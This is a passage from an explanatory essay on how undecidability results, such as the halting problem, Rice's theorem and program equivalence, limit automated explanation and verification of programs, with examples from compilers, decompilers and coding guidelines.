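# Limits on explaining algorithms: what undecidability rules out, and which cases stay tractable

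## What a general method for explaining algorithms would have to do

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Stephen Kleene, Emil Post and Alan Turing laid its foundations in the 1930s and 1940s, when they defined mechanical procedures exactly and found that some clearly stated problems cannot be solved this way. Several of these problems concern computer programs, such as whether a program will ever stop or whether two programs always give the same result. People who want an algorithm explained tend to ask similar questions, so the theorems also limit how far anyone can automate explanation. The limits apply to methods that must work for every program, and don't prevent anyone from explaining a particular program, which programmers do routinely.

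### A program and the function it computes

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a program is an algorithm written as a finite text in a fixed language such as Python. The program's behaviour, as seen from outside, is whether it halts (stops) on each input and what it outputs when it does. Much of the difficulty comes from the fact that the text is finite but the behaviour usually covers infinitely many inputs.

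Here are two programs that take a whole number n, zero or larger, and add up the numbers from 1 to n.

```
Program A:   total = 0
             for i from 1 to n:  total = total + i
             output total

Program B:   output n × (n + 1) / 2
```

On input 4, program A adds 1, 2, 3 and 4, while program B halves 4 × 5. Both output 10. They agree for every n, because writing the sum once forwards and once backwards gives n pairs that each add up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Mathematicians say that A and B compute the same function. A function in this sense is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, not the steps between them. If a program runs forever on some input, its function has no value there.

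Containing a loop is a syntactic property, a property of the program's text, which A has and B lacks. Outputting 10 on input 4 is a semantic property. It depends only on behaviour, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Running time is not a semantic property, though it is easy to mistake for one. Program A needs more and more additions as n grows and program B does not, yet their behaviour in the sense above is identical. A simple text search can determine whether a program contains a loop, but the properties people care about are usually semantic, and no text search can check those so easily.

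### What an explanation claims

For the theorems to apply, an explanation must be a claim about an algorithm's behaviour that is either true or false. Typical claims are that the program always stops, that a certain line never affects the result, that certain inputs determined the output, or that a certain part is responsible for the behaviour. This is narrower than everyday use, in which people often call something an explanation if it leaves a listener feeling that they understand.

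Claims that explain a program's behaviour can cover more cases than they seem to. If a line never matters, deleting it leaves the behaviour unchanged on every input, so the claim is that two programs compute the same function. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant's income and debts determined the outcome. This means the program would have refused anyone with that income and those debts, whatever their age, address or job. Computer scientists call such a set of inputs a sufficient reason. Saying that one part of a program is responsible for the program's outputs means that this part would still produce the same outputs with the rest switched off.

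Testing a few cases cannot prove a claim about all cases, but a single counterexample refutes it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter that runs on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A proposed explanation is that the filter rejects any message containing a certain handful of suspicious keywords. This explanation is false exactly when the filter accepts some message containing all of those keywords. Checking it therefore means determining whether any such message exists among all possible messages.

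### Three demands

A fully general method would be automatic, sound and complete. Sälzer and colleagues call this combination the holy grail of both verification, which certifies that a model has some safety property, and interpretation, which explains what the model does.

A method is automatic if it runs without anyone's insight along the way. In practice, it is a program that takes as input the text of another program and a claim about it. The theorems are about programs, so applying them to all automatic methods assumes that any mechanical procedure can be written as a program. Hofstra (2007), in *Recursion Theory*, gives the reason for accepting this. Mathematicians have formalised the idea of a mechanical procedure in several quite different ways, including Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) and the lambda calculus (a notation for defining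 functions), and all of them yield the same class of computable functions. Church's thesis is that this class captures everything "mechanical" could mean. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "mechanical" is an informal idea, but the agreement among the formalisations is strong evidence for it. Languages that can express every computation in this class, with no fixed limit on time or memory, are called Turing-complete, and most ordinary programming languages are, if one ignores the finite memory of real machines.

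A sound method asserts only true claims. A complete method eventually asserts every true claim of the kind it deals with, for every program.

Giving up one of the demands makes the others easier to meet. A method that never makes a claim is automatic and sound, and one that accepts every claim is automatic and complete, but neither is useful. A mathematician who spends a month on a single program may well reach a correct and thorough explanation of it, but that process is not automatic.

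No method can meet all three requirements at once for every claim of the form "this program halts on this input" and its denial. Suppose one did. For any program and input, either the claim or its denial is true. Because the method is complete, it would eventually assert the true one, and because it is sound, it would never assert the false one. Anyone could then find out whether any program halts on a given input by running the method and waiting for its answer. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Sälzer and colleagues prove a comparable result for some classes of transformer, and note that it leaves incomplete methods possible.

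### The Goldbach program

One very short program shows how much a general method would have to know.

```
n = 4
while n is a sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
halt
```

The program tests whether each even number n, starting from 4, is a sum of two primes. Each test is routine, since the program only has to check whether p and n − p are both prime for each p from 2 to n − 2. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and carries on. It takes no input and prints nothing, so the only thing to know about its behaviour is whether it halts. It halts if and only if some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes.

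Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It dates from a 1742 exchange of letters between Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler, who was certain it was true but could not prove it. By 2013, Tomás Oliveira e Silva's distributed computer search had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so a program that looks for one by checking even numbers in order would run for a long time before it halted, if it ever did.

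Goldbach's conjecture was still open in late November 2026, though mathematicians had made progress on it with AI. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that September that every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, because primes have one prime factor but non-primes such as 8 and 12 can also have an odd number (three each). In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved the weaker version only for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about the distribution of primes. In November 2026, as 韩 reported in *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's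 model Claude, and released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The mathematician Xu Wenqiang told reporters that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture may now be closer.

So a reader can understand every character of this program and still not know whether it halts. For any conjecture that all whole numbers pass some test a program can carry out, a similar program can search for a counterexample and halt only if it finds one. A general method for deciding whether programs halt would therefore have to settle every such conjecture. Mathematicians have built a program that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that this program runs forever.

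Proving that no general method exists requires an argument about all programs together. The Goldbach program doesn't prove it, because it is a single hard case that somebody may settle next year.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

The standard vocabulary applies to families of questions. "Is n prime?" is a family with one question for each whole number n, and "Does program P halt on input x?" is a family with one question for each pair of P and x.

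A family is decidable if some program stops with the correct answer in every case. Primality is decidable. So is whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of true and false to its letters, since a program can check every assignment. A family is undecidable if no such program exists. Hofstra stresses that this means no method can exist, not just that nobody has found one yet. Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and Church proved that no program can tell in every case whether one of its formulas has a proof. Whether a program halts is also undecidable, and Rice's theorem of 1951 extends this to every semantic property of programs except those that all programs share or all programs lack.

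By definition, a problem is decidable if a correct program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program that is. Whether the Goldbach program halts is therefore decidable when taken as a single question, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. A less trivial case is Hofstra's question of whether the decimal digits of π contain n sevens in a row. Hofstra lists its status as unknown, but it is decidable under the strict definition. If runs of every length occur, a program that always answers "yes" is correct. Otherwise there is a longest run, of k sevens, and the correct program answers "yes" when n is at most k and "no" when n is larger. Nobody knows which of these programs is correct. Not knowing the answer to a single case, such as the Goldbach program, is therefore different from undecidability.

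A family is semi-decidable if some program eventually answers "yes" in every "yes" case and never in a "no" case, where it may run forever. Halting on a given input is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. Provability in predicate logic is also semi-decidable, because a program can generate all possible proofs one after another and check whether each proves the formula. If the formula has no proof, the search never ends.

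The Goldbach program shows this asymmetry. In The Irish Times' *Goldbach’s conjecture*, Peter Lynch points out that a finite search would confirm any counterexample, but no amount of checking can prove the conjecture. He concludes that if the conjecture can never be settled from the usual axioms of mathematics, it must be true, because if it were false, it could be proved false.

Determining whether a program halts on every input is harder than determining whether it halts on one given input. Testing by running the program would mean waiting for infinitely many runs, and the problem, unlike halting on one input, is not semi-decidable.

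### Too slow, or not enough information

Much of the trouble with explanations in practice comes from intractability rather than undecidability. A problem is intractable if it can be solved but every method is believed, or proved, to need too much time. The usual dividing line is polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class in which the evidence, and the time to check it, may grow exponentially with the input's length. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method.

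A small change to a question about transformers can turn it from undecidable into decidable but hard. Sälzer and colleagues ask whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, which is undecidable for one idealised class of transformers. If the question covers only inputs up to some length n, it becomes decidable for every transformer that a program can simulate, because the program can try all the inputs. For classes that include the idealised one, this bounded question is NP-complete when n is written as a row of n strokes. When n is written in binary, where a few digits can specify a very large n, it is among the hardest problems in NEXPTIME. Trying every input is already infeasible at length 100, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of that length.

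Underdetermination is a separate problem, in which an explanation is true and easy to check but still doesn't settle the question someone wants it to answer. For example, suppose two programs each take inputs x and y, which are either 0 or 1. The program OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the program COPY outputs x and ignores y. When both inputs are 1, both programs output 1, and for both it is correct that x = 1 fixed the output, since changing y would make no difference. But if x had been 0 and y still 1, OR would have output 1 and COPY would have output 0. Someone who has only the explanation cannot tell which output they would have gotten, because the explanation fits both programs equally well. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, and they would need more information about the program itself.

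## Why no program can decide whether every program halts

The halting problem is to determine, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually stops when run on x. A decider for it would be a program H that takes the text of p and the input x, always stops, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Suppose such an H exists. Then it is easy to write another program, D.

```
D(p):   if H(p, p) outputs "halts":  loop forever
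        otherwise:  halt
```

D takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If p halts, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. A program can take its own text as input. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source file, and many compilers compile themselves.

Now we run D on its own text. If H(D, D) outputs "halts", D enters the loop and never halts. If H(D, D) outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H exists.

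The argument also applies to real programs that try to decide halting. We can build D from any such candidate instead of H, then run the candidate on the pair (D, D). If it outputs "halts" or "runs forever", it is wrong, for the reasons just given. If it never outputs anything, D waits for it forever, so the correct output was "runs forever" and the candidate failed to produce it. Given any proposed decider, we can therefore quickly write a program on which it fails.

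A programmer can patch H to give the correct output for D, but the patched program H′ fails in the same way on a new program D′ that uses H′. H also fails on copies of D that differ only by an added comment, when each copy is given its own text as input. Every candidate fails on infinitely many cases. If one failed on only finitely many, a programmer could correct them all with a table of answers, and the result would decide halting for every program, which is impossible.

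### The diagonal

The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table in which each row is a program and each column is the text of one of those programs, used as input. Let P1 be a program that halts at once, and P2 one that loops forever. Let P3 halt if its input contains the word "loop", and otherwise loop forever. The texts of P2, P3 and D all contain "loop".

| Program | run on text of P1 | run on text of P2 | run on text of P3 | run on text of D |
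|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | halts | halts | halts |
| P2 | runs forever | **runs forever** | runs forever | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | halts | **halts** | halts |
| D | runs forever | halts | runs forever | **?** |

The bold entries on the diagonal show what each program does on its own text. D's row reverses them, so it differs from P1's row in the first column, from P2's in the second and from P3's in the third. A full table would list every program, shortest first, and D's row would differ from every row in it. But if H is a program, then D is too, so D must have a row in the table. The contradiction is at the question mark, D's entry for its own text, which would have to be the opposite of itself.

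Georg Cantor had used the same method to prove that no list contains all the real numbers. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains how the two arguments differ. In Cantor's proof, the false assumption is that a complete list exists. Programs can be listed because they are finite texts, so the false assumption here is that some program can compute the entries of the table.

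### What Turing proved in 1936

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. In *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) compared that paper with eleven such attributions and found that Turing never states the halting problem or uses the word "halt" in it.

Turing's machines print the binary digits of a real number, and a machine that works properly goes on printing forever. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, calls a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. The word "circular" is misleading, because a circular machine need not repeat itself. Hamkins and Nenu imagine a machine that prints a digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2). If there are only finitely many such pairs,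 the machine is circular, yet it keeps searching ever larger numbers without repeating itself. They suspect that some readers take "circular" to mean "never halts", and so believe that Turing was writing about halting.

Turing proved that no machine can tell which machines are circle-free. If one could, another machine could go through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treat each as the code of a machine, and keep only the circle-free ones. For the n-th machine it keeps, it would compute that machine's n-th digit and write it down. Each stage would end after finitely many steps, so this machine would be circle-free and would eventually reach its own code. To find the digit to write there, it would first have to compute that same digit. It would never finish, so it would print no more digits and would be circular, which is a contradiction. Turing knew a shorter proof, in which the machine writes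 the opposite of each digit. He considered it sound but worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

Turing then showed that no machine can decide whether any given machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Suppose a decider for printing exists. For any machine M, let M₁ be a copy that prints some other symbol in place of its first 0, M₂ a copy that does so for its first two 0s, and so on. Let G be a machine that applies the decider to M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, and prints 0 only if it finds one that never prints 0. If M prints infinitely many 0s, G never prints 0, and otherwise it does, so applying the decider to G determines which is the case. Together with the same test for 1, this would settle whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do in general.

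Hamkins and Nenu regard the printing problem as almost the same as the halting problem. Anyone can alter a program to print a special symbol just before it halts, or to halt as soon as it prints one. The circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so proving it undecidable does not by itself prove that halting is. Kleene gave the halting version, with the now familiar argument, in his 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, but they also write that nothing like the modern self-referential proof appears in his paper. The paper has no such argument about halting, but Turing's machine does encounter its own code, and his contradiction arises at that point.

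### How a program can obtain its own text

D gets its own text because someone supplies it as input. In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a shorter version, in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, with no input at all. egdaylight, who writes about the history of computing, reprints it. In the notation used here, with T as the supposed decider for programs without input, it reads:

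```
P:   if T(P) outputs "halts":  loop forever
     otherwise:  halt
```

This looks more suspicious than D because T needs the text of P. P therefore seems to have to contain its own complete text and some other instructions, which would make it longer than itself. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows how to write a program that can use its own text. Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short paper (Moschovakis, 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*).

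The idea works in English too. The course notes *Recursion Theorem* use the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows it prints both the instruction and the quotation. The same words serve as both the instruction and the text to be copied, so nothing has to contain itself.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any program F that takes a text and an input x, there is a program Z that does on every x exactly what F does on the text of Z and x. A programmer can therefore write a program that uses its own text.

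The proof uses a program S that takes the text of a two-input program t and a value y, and outputs the text of t with its first input fixed at y. Let E be the program that, on inputs t and x, computes S(t, t) and runs F on the result and x. Let Z be S(E, E). Since Z is E with its first input fixed at E, running Z on x means running E on E and x, which means running F on S(E, E) and x. Because S(E, E) is Z, this is the same as running F on Z and x, as the theorem requires.

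F, S and E are ordinary programs, and none of them mentions itself. Hofstra calls the result "a diagonalization argument without the usual punchline". The construction always yields a program, even when the specification sounds contradictory. For example, there is a program Z whose output on every input is one more than its output on its own text. This is not a contradiction, because Z runs forever on its own text. Likewise, if T is a program, so is Strachey's P. Halting is therefore undecidable even for programs that take no input.

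### A proof from Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such method exists. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses this result to prove that halting is undecidable.

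For any polynomial, one can write a program that tries every combination of values for the variables in a fixed order and halts when the polynomial equals zero. For x² − y² − z² − 1, the program halts at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0. For x² + 1, it runs forever. A program that decided halting could determine whether each search ends, and so whether each equation has a solution. No program can do that for every polynomial. Brossard has also published a single C program that takes the polynomial as its input, so halting is undecidable even for one fixed program whose input varies. This argument does not require running a program on its own text or including a copy of the supposed decider in the searches.

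The only difficult part left is the theorem about equations. For this, Brossard relies on Larchey-Wendling and Forster (2020), *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)*, who checked a proof of it with the proof assistant Coq. Their proof is a chain of reductions, which are computable translations of one question into another that preserve the answer. The chain starts from the halting problem for Turing machines, passes through a puzzle about matching strings, machines that only count up and down, and John Conway's language FRACTRAN, whose programs are lists of fractions, and ends at polynomial equations. So anyone who could solve all the equations could solve the halting problem.

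Brossard argues in the opposite direction, from the theorem about equations to halting, but his own table of assumptions traces that theorem back to halting. He explains that the library of Coq proofs to which Larchey-Wendling and Forster contributed defines a problem as "undecidable" if a decider for it would let a program list all the Turing machines that never halt. Proving that no program can produce that list still takes a diagonal argument.

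Brossard also claims that his proof has the advantage of not needing the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, which he says Turing's argument needs. But the diagonal argument doesn't need it either. Suppose D halts on its own text exactly when it doesn't. If D halted, it would not halt, so it does not halt. But then it does halt, which is a contradiction. No step assumes in advance that D either halts or runs forever. Brossard makes much the same point elsewhere in the paper, saying that one can prove the halting set undecidable constructively, by refuting a supposed decider.

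The proof from equations answers a common objection to the diagonal argument. *Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions* (2026) argues that the diagonal argument only produces a paradoxical program, so it doesn't rule out a halting decider once such programs are set aside. But no program can decide halting even for the programs that search for solutions to equations, and those aren't paradoxical. For any actual H, D is also an ordinary program with definite behaviour, and the paradox appears only when one assumes that H is always right.

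### One method for all programs

Each individual halting question is decidable, including the one about the Goldbach program, but the theorem rules out a single method that answers correctly for every program and input.

Each program still either halts on a given input or doesn't, and people can often find out which. A program without loops or self-calls always halts. A program that returns to exactly the same state, memory included, will repeat itself forever, and a monitor can detect this. For any finite collection of programs, a table of correct answers is a decider, although someone has to find the answers, and nobody yet has for the Goldbach program. Turing remarks in a footnote that one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free. He also allows that people might be able to calculate any given part of the sequence of digits that records which machines are circle-free,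 "but not by a uniform process", because sooner or later they would need an essentially new method.

The halting function, which pairs each program and input with the right answer, also exists. Strachey concluded in 1965 that his T "cannot exist", but H.G. ApSimon replied in the same journal that it exists by definition, even where nobody knows its value. As egdaylight observes, Strachey should have concluded that T is not computable. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) likewise describes the halting function as a valid mathematical function that no always-halting machine can compute.

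A method that is always right when it says a program runs forever must miss some programs that do. Let V be a sound method that certifies, for some programs, that they run forever on their own text. Let C be the program that takes a text p, runs V on it, halts if V certifies p, and runs forever otherwise. If C halted on its own text, V would have falsely certified that C runs forever on it. So C runs forever on its own text, and V never certifies it. For any sound method, one can therefore write down a true claim that it misses. The logician Emil Post studied sets with this feature in 1944 and called them creative. In the general definition given by Moschovakis, for any program that lists only things outside the set, one can compute something else outside the set that the list leaves out.

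### Faster machines, randomness and learned predictors

Faster computers make no difference, because the proof never limits how long H may take. A quantum computer makes none either, since an ordinary computer can simulate it, though very slowly. (Machines with a fixed finite memory are a separate case, because they have only finitely many states.)

A more radical idea is to add an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly outputs whether any ordinary program halts. Programs that can consult the oracle do decide the ordinary halting problem. But they can't decide halting for all programs that consult the oracle, because someone can write a version of D that consults it too. *Diagonalization Without Relativization* (2026) describes this for the closely related question of whether a machine accepts its input. An oracle can decide that question for ordinary machines, but no machine with the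 oracle can decide it for all machines with the oracle. Hamkins and Nenu make the general point that, for essentially any notion of computability, no procedure of a given kind decides halting for all programs of that kind.

Randomness fails for a different reason. Suppose a coin-flipping program gives the right answer with probability above one half for every p and x. An ordinary program can try all possible sequences of flips, shortest first, and add up the probability of those that lead to "halts" and of those that lead to "runs forever". The total for the right answer must eventually pass one half, and the total for the wrong answer never can. The ordinary program could therefore decide halting by giving the answer whose total passes one half, but no ordinary program can decide halting.

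Randomness does help if only the runs that stop are counted. Suppose a program outputs "runs forever" at once with probability one tenth, and otherwise runs p on x and outputs "halts" if p stops. If p halts, nine runs in ten give the right answer. If p runs forever, the only runs that stop are those that output "runs forever", which is correct. So in both cases, most of the runs that stop are correct. This is no use in practice, because when p runs forever, nine runs in ten never stop, and an observer can't tell whether a run that is still going will stop later. Discarding the runs that never stop would require a program that decides halting.

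*What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (2026) studies machines of this kind. When the size of the majority can be computed, an ordinary program can arrive at the machine's answers by giving a provisional answer and revising it, and it can compute in advance a limit on the number of revisions. For halting, one revision is enough. The program starts with "runs forever" and switches to "halts" if p stops. But no program can always tell whether a provisional "runs forever" is final.

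A learned predictor, such as a neural network trained on millions of programs and their outcomes, is also a program, made up of its weights and the code that runs them. D can call it like any other H. If it samples its answers, the argument about coin flips applies. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies this result to language models, reasoning that a model that reliably answered halting questions would yield a decider, so every model must go seriously wrong on infinitely many of them. Those failures may still include only a tiny share of the programs people write, and how often models are right about those programs has to be measured.

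More training data doesn't remove this limit either. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) considers a learner that has to identify a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. For any machine T and input w, the paper constructs two programs that give different outputs only on inputs long enough for T to halt on w. If T never halts on w, the programs agree on every input. If a program could compute how long the examples must be for the learner to tell any two programs apart, testing this pair on all inputs up to that length would show whether T halts on w. So no program can compute that length.

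*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a deterministic system that is accurate (never makes a false claim) and trusted (people assume that it is accurate) can't be human-level at determining whether a particular program halts on a particular input. In the construction with V and C, people who trust V can work out that C runs forever on its own text, but V can't claim this without being wrong. V can still be good at ordinary programs, since the program it misses is built from V itself. The proof also doesn't show that people are better in general. If a program could reproduce everything that some person would ever say about halting, the same construction would produce a program about which that person either says nothing or is wrong.

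## Why other questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable too

To prove that another question about programs is undecidable, it is enough to show that a method for answering it would also decide halting. This is a reduction from the halting problem to the new question, and it makes it unnecessary to repeat the diagonal argument each time.

Take the question of whether a program ever outputs 0, on any input at all. For any program M and input w, one can write this program:

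```
Q(n):   run M on w, and discard whatever it outputs
        output 0
```

Q ignores its input n, so if M halts on w, Q outputs 0 on every input. If M runs forever on w, Q never reaches its second line and outputs nothing. Suppose some program Z could tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs 0. We could then find out whether M halts on w by writing the text of Q and giving it to Z. Writing Q only means copying M and w into a template, and nobody has to run it. Z would therefore decide halting, which no program can do, so Z cannot exist.

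To prove that a question is undecidable, we have to show that a decider for it could be used to solve the halting problem. Reducing the question to the halting problem does not prove this, because decidable questions can be reduced to it too. For example, a program can search for a divisor of an integer n > 1 between 2 and n − 1, halt if it finds one, and otherwise loop forever. A halting decider could then tell whether n is prime, but primality is decidable without one.

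### Rice's theorem

The argument does not depend on the number 0. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses a program E that runs forever on every input. Suppose E lacks the property, and let Y be some program that has it. Given M and w, we write:

```
Q(n):   run M on w, and discard whatever it outputs
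        run Y on n, and output the result
```

If M halts on w, Q behaves like Y on every input. A semantic property depends only on behaviour, so Q has the property too. If M runs forever on w, Q runs forever on every input, as E does, so it lacks the property. Running a decider for the property on Q would therefore show whether M halts on w.

If a property holds for E, such as never outputting 0, the same construction shows that the opposite property is undecidable. The original property is then undecidable too, because swapping the answers of a decider for it would give a decider for its opposite.

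Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it two years later in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. His proof differs from the modern one. He considered the set of numbers that a program outputs over all its inputs. Suppose a property holds for some finite set of outputs but fails for a larger set that contains it. For any program N, one can write a new program that outputs the finite set, and adds the rest of the larger set only if N ever outputs something. The new program has the property exactly when N never outputs anything. No program can list all the programs that never output anything, so no program can list all those with the property either.

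Rice also showed that no program can list all the programs whose output sets have a property that only infinite sets have. It follows that if a program can list all the programs whose output sets have some property, and there is at least one, then the set of all numbers has that property. If a program could decide a property that some output sets have and others lack, it would be possible to list both the programs whose sets have the property and those whose sets lack it. The set of all numbers would then have to both have the property and lack it, which is impossible.

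Rice's argument also helps show which properties are at least semi-decidable. "Outputs 0 on some input" is semi-decidable because a checker can run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps until a 0 appears. "Never outputs 0" is not semi-decidable, because the empty set of outputs has this property but the larger set {0} does not.

Rice proved in the same paper that the theorem still holds even if the decider only has to be right about programs that halt on every input. This version is about a program's whole set of outputs. It doesn't cover whether such a program outputs 0 on input 7, which we can find out by running it.

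### Code that never runs

Code that never runs may be a sign of a mistake, so programmers want tools to find it. Such a tool must determine whether any input makes the program reach a given line. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, because two programs can behave identically although only one of them contains an unreachable line, so reachability is not a semantic property. The reduction still works, however. In the first program Q above, the line "output 0" runs exactly when M halts on w, so a tool that found every unreachable line and never flagged a reachable one would decide the halting problem.

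In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) use a similar argument for division by zero. They replace every division in a program with a version that can't fail, then add a division by zero just before each point where the program can stop. The new program divides by zero exactly when the old one halts.

MISRA C is a set of coding guidelines for the C language that the car industry adopted in 1998 and that other makers of safety-critical software now use. It has 158 rules that concern only the source code and the compiler, and 37 of them are undecidable. One forbids unreachable code, and another forbids dead code, which in MISRA C means operations that run but could be deleted without changing the program's behaviour.

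A team can prove that it has followed the rule on unreachable code by testing the program until every statement has run at least once. Bagnara and colleagues argue that nobody can prove compliance with the rule on dead code, because that would mean showing, for every combination of operations, that deleting those operations changes the program's behaviour. Each combination is easier to check than they suggest, since one input for which the program outputs different results with and without those operations is enough. But the number of combinations doubles with every added operation and exceeds 10¹⁸ at 60 operations, so their conclusion holds in practice.

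Compilers answer a weaker question. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) describes liveness analysis, which looks for assignments whose value the rest of the program doesn't use. In the sequence x := 1; y := y + 1; x := 2, a compiler can delete the first assignment because nothing reads x before the last one overwrites it. The usual analysis assumes that the program might take any path through its text. Anything it marks as unused is unused, but it misses some cases. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (2017) gives the example of x = y − y. The result is always 0, so computing y beforehand was useless, but a purely syntactic analysis counts y as used because the program reads it.

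Undecidability does not explain every optimization that a compiler misses. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) reports five bugs in which compilers failed to remove dead code. In one, GCC could reduce a loop to a constant, but not after the researchers added two conditional statements that never took effect. An older version of GCC had handled the altered code correctly.

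### Whether two programs do the same thing

Rewriting a program to make it clearer should leave its behaviour unchanged, and so should decompiling it, which means recovering readable source code from machine code. Checking this exactly means deciding whether two programs compute the same function, which is undecidable even if one of them is fixed. For example, program B from the first section outputs n × (n + 1) / 2. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes the same function as B, because this is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

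Equivalence is in fact harder than halting, because neither "yes" nor "no" is semi-decidable. Two variations on B show why:

```
Q1(n):  run M on w, and discard whatever it outputs
        output n × (n + 1) / 2

Q2(n):  run M on w for n steps
        if M has halted:  loop forever
        otherwise:  output n × (n + 1) / 2
```

Q1 is equivalent to B exactly when M halts on w, and Q2 is equivalent to B exactly when M runs forever on w. Suppose a method eventually confirmed every true equivalence. If M runs forever on w, the method would eventually confirm that Q2 is equivalent to B. We could then decide whether M halts on w by running M alongside the method until either M halts or the method confirms the equivalence. A method that eventually detected every difference would also let us decide this, because Q1 differs from B exactly when M runs forever on w. Halting is undecidable, so neither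 method can exist.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, uses the fact that no program can list all the programs for a given function. His proof implies a limit on tools that rewrite programs by fixed rules. Suppose a tool has finitely many computable rules, each of which turns any program into an equivalent one. Applying them in every possible order to a single starting program can't list every equivalent program, so there is always one the tool can't produce. One of his examples is a file that contains two programs and a switch that selects which one runs. Flipping the switch is a tiny edit, but no rule can do it safely for every file, because the rule would have to recognise when the two programs are equivalent.

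Tools for checking decompiled code therefore don't try to decide equivalence in every case. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) presents a tool that compares two C functions and outputs either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". It pairs each loop in one function with a loop in the other and tries to prove that matching iterations have the same effects. The tool proved equivalence for 51.4% of 1,565 pairs of original and decompiled functions that should have been equivalent, all from code compiled without optimisation. For optimised code the share was between 43% and 45%.

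Most of these failures had little to do with undecidability. The tool crashed on 17% of the unoptimised pairs. Dramko and colleagues also examined 30 pairs that it had failed to prove equivalent, and traced 17 of those failures to bugs, faulty test data and missing features. In another four, the decompiled code was wrong. Only nine came from limits of the method. The tool is also not perfectly sound, since it wrongly declared five pairs equivalent in a separate test with 881 functions.

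Another approach is to check whether two texts match, which is decidable. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recompiles the recovered source code and checks whether the result has the same machine instructions as the original, apart from concrete addresses. If the compiler is correct, a match is strong evidence that the source code is faithful. But faithful source code can compile to different instructions and fail the check.

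In *DeCompCert*, Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) obtained a proof of faithfulness by restricting their decompiler to the output of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Search procedures, which may make mistakes, propose pieces of source code, and a checker that the researchers have proved correct accepts or rejects them. At one stage, for example, the checker runs part of CompCert on the proposal and accepts it only if the output is exactly the code that stage started from. The decompiler succeeded in all 3,173 test cases when it had each function's signature (the types of its inputs and outputs). Without the signatures, it succeeded in 82.4% of 3,164 cases. When the search fails, the decompiler produces no certified source code.

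Checkers for compiler optimisations face the same problem with loops. Alive2, the leading checker for the LLVM compiler, examines a loop only up to a fixed number of iterations. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that it therefore misses errors that appear only in later iterations.

### The smallest slice

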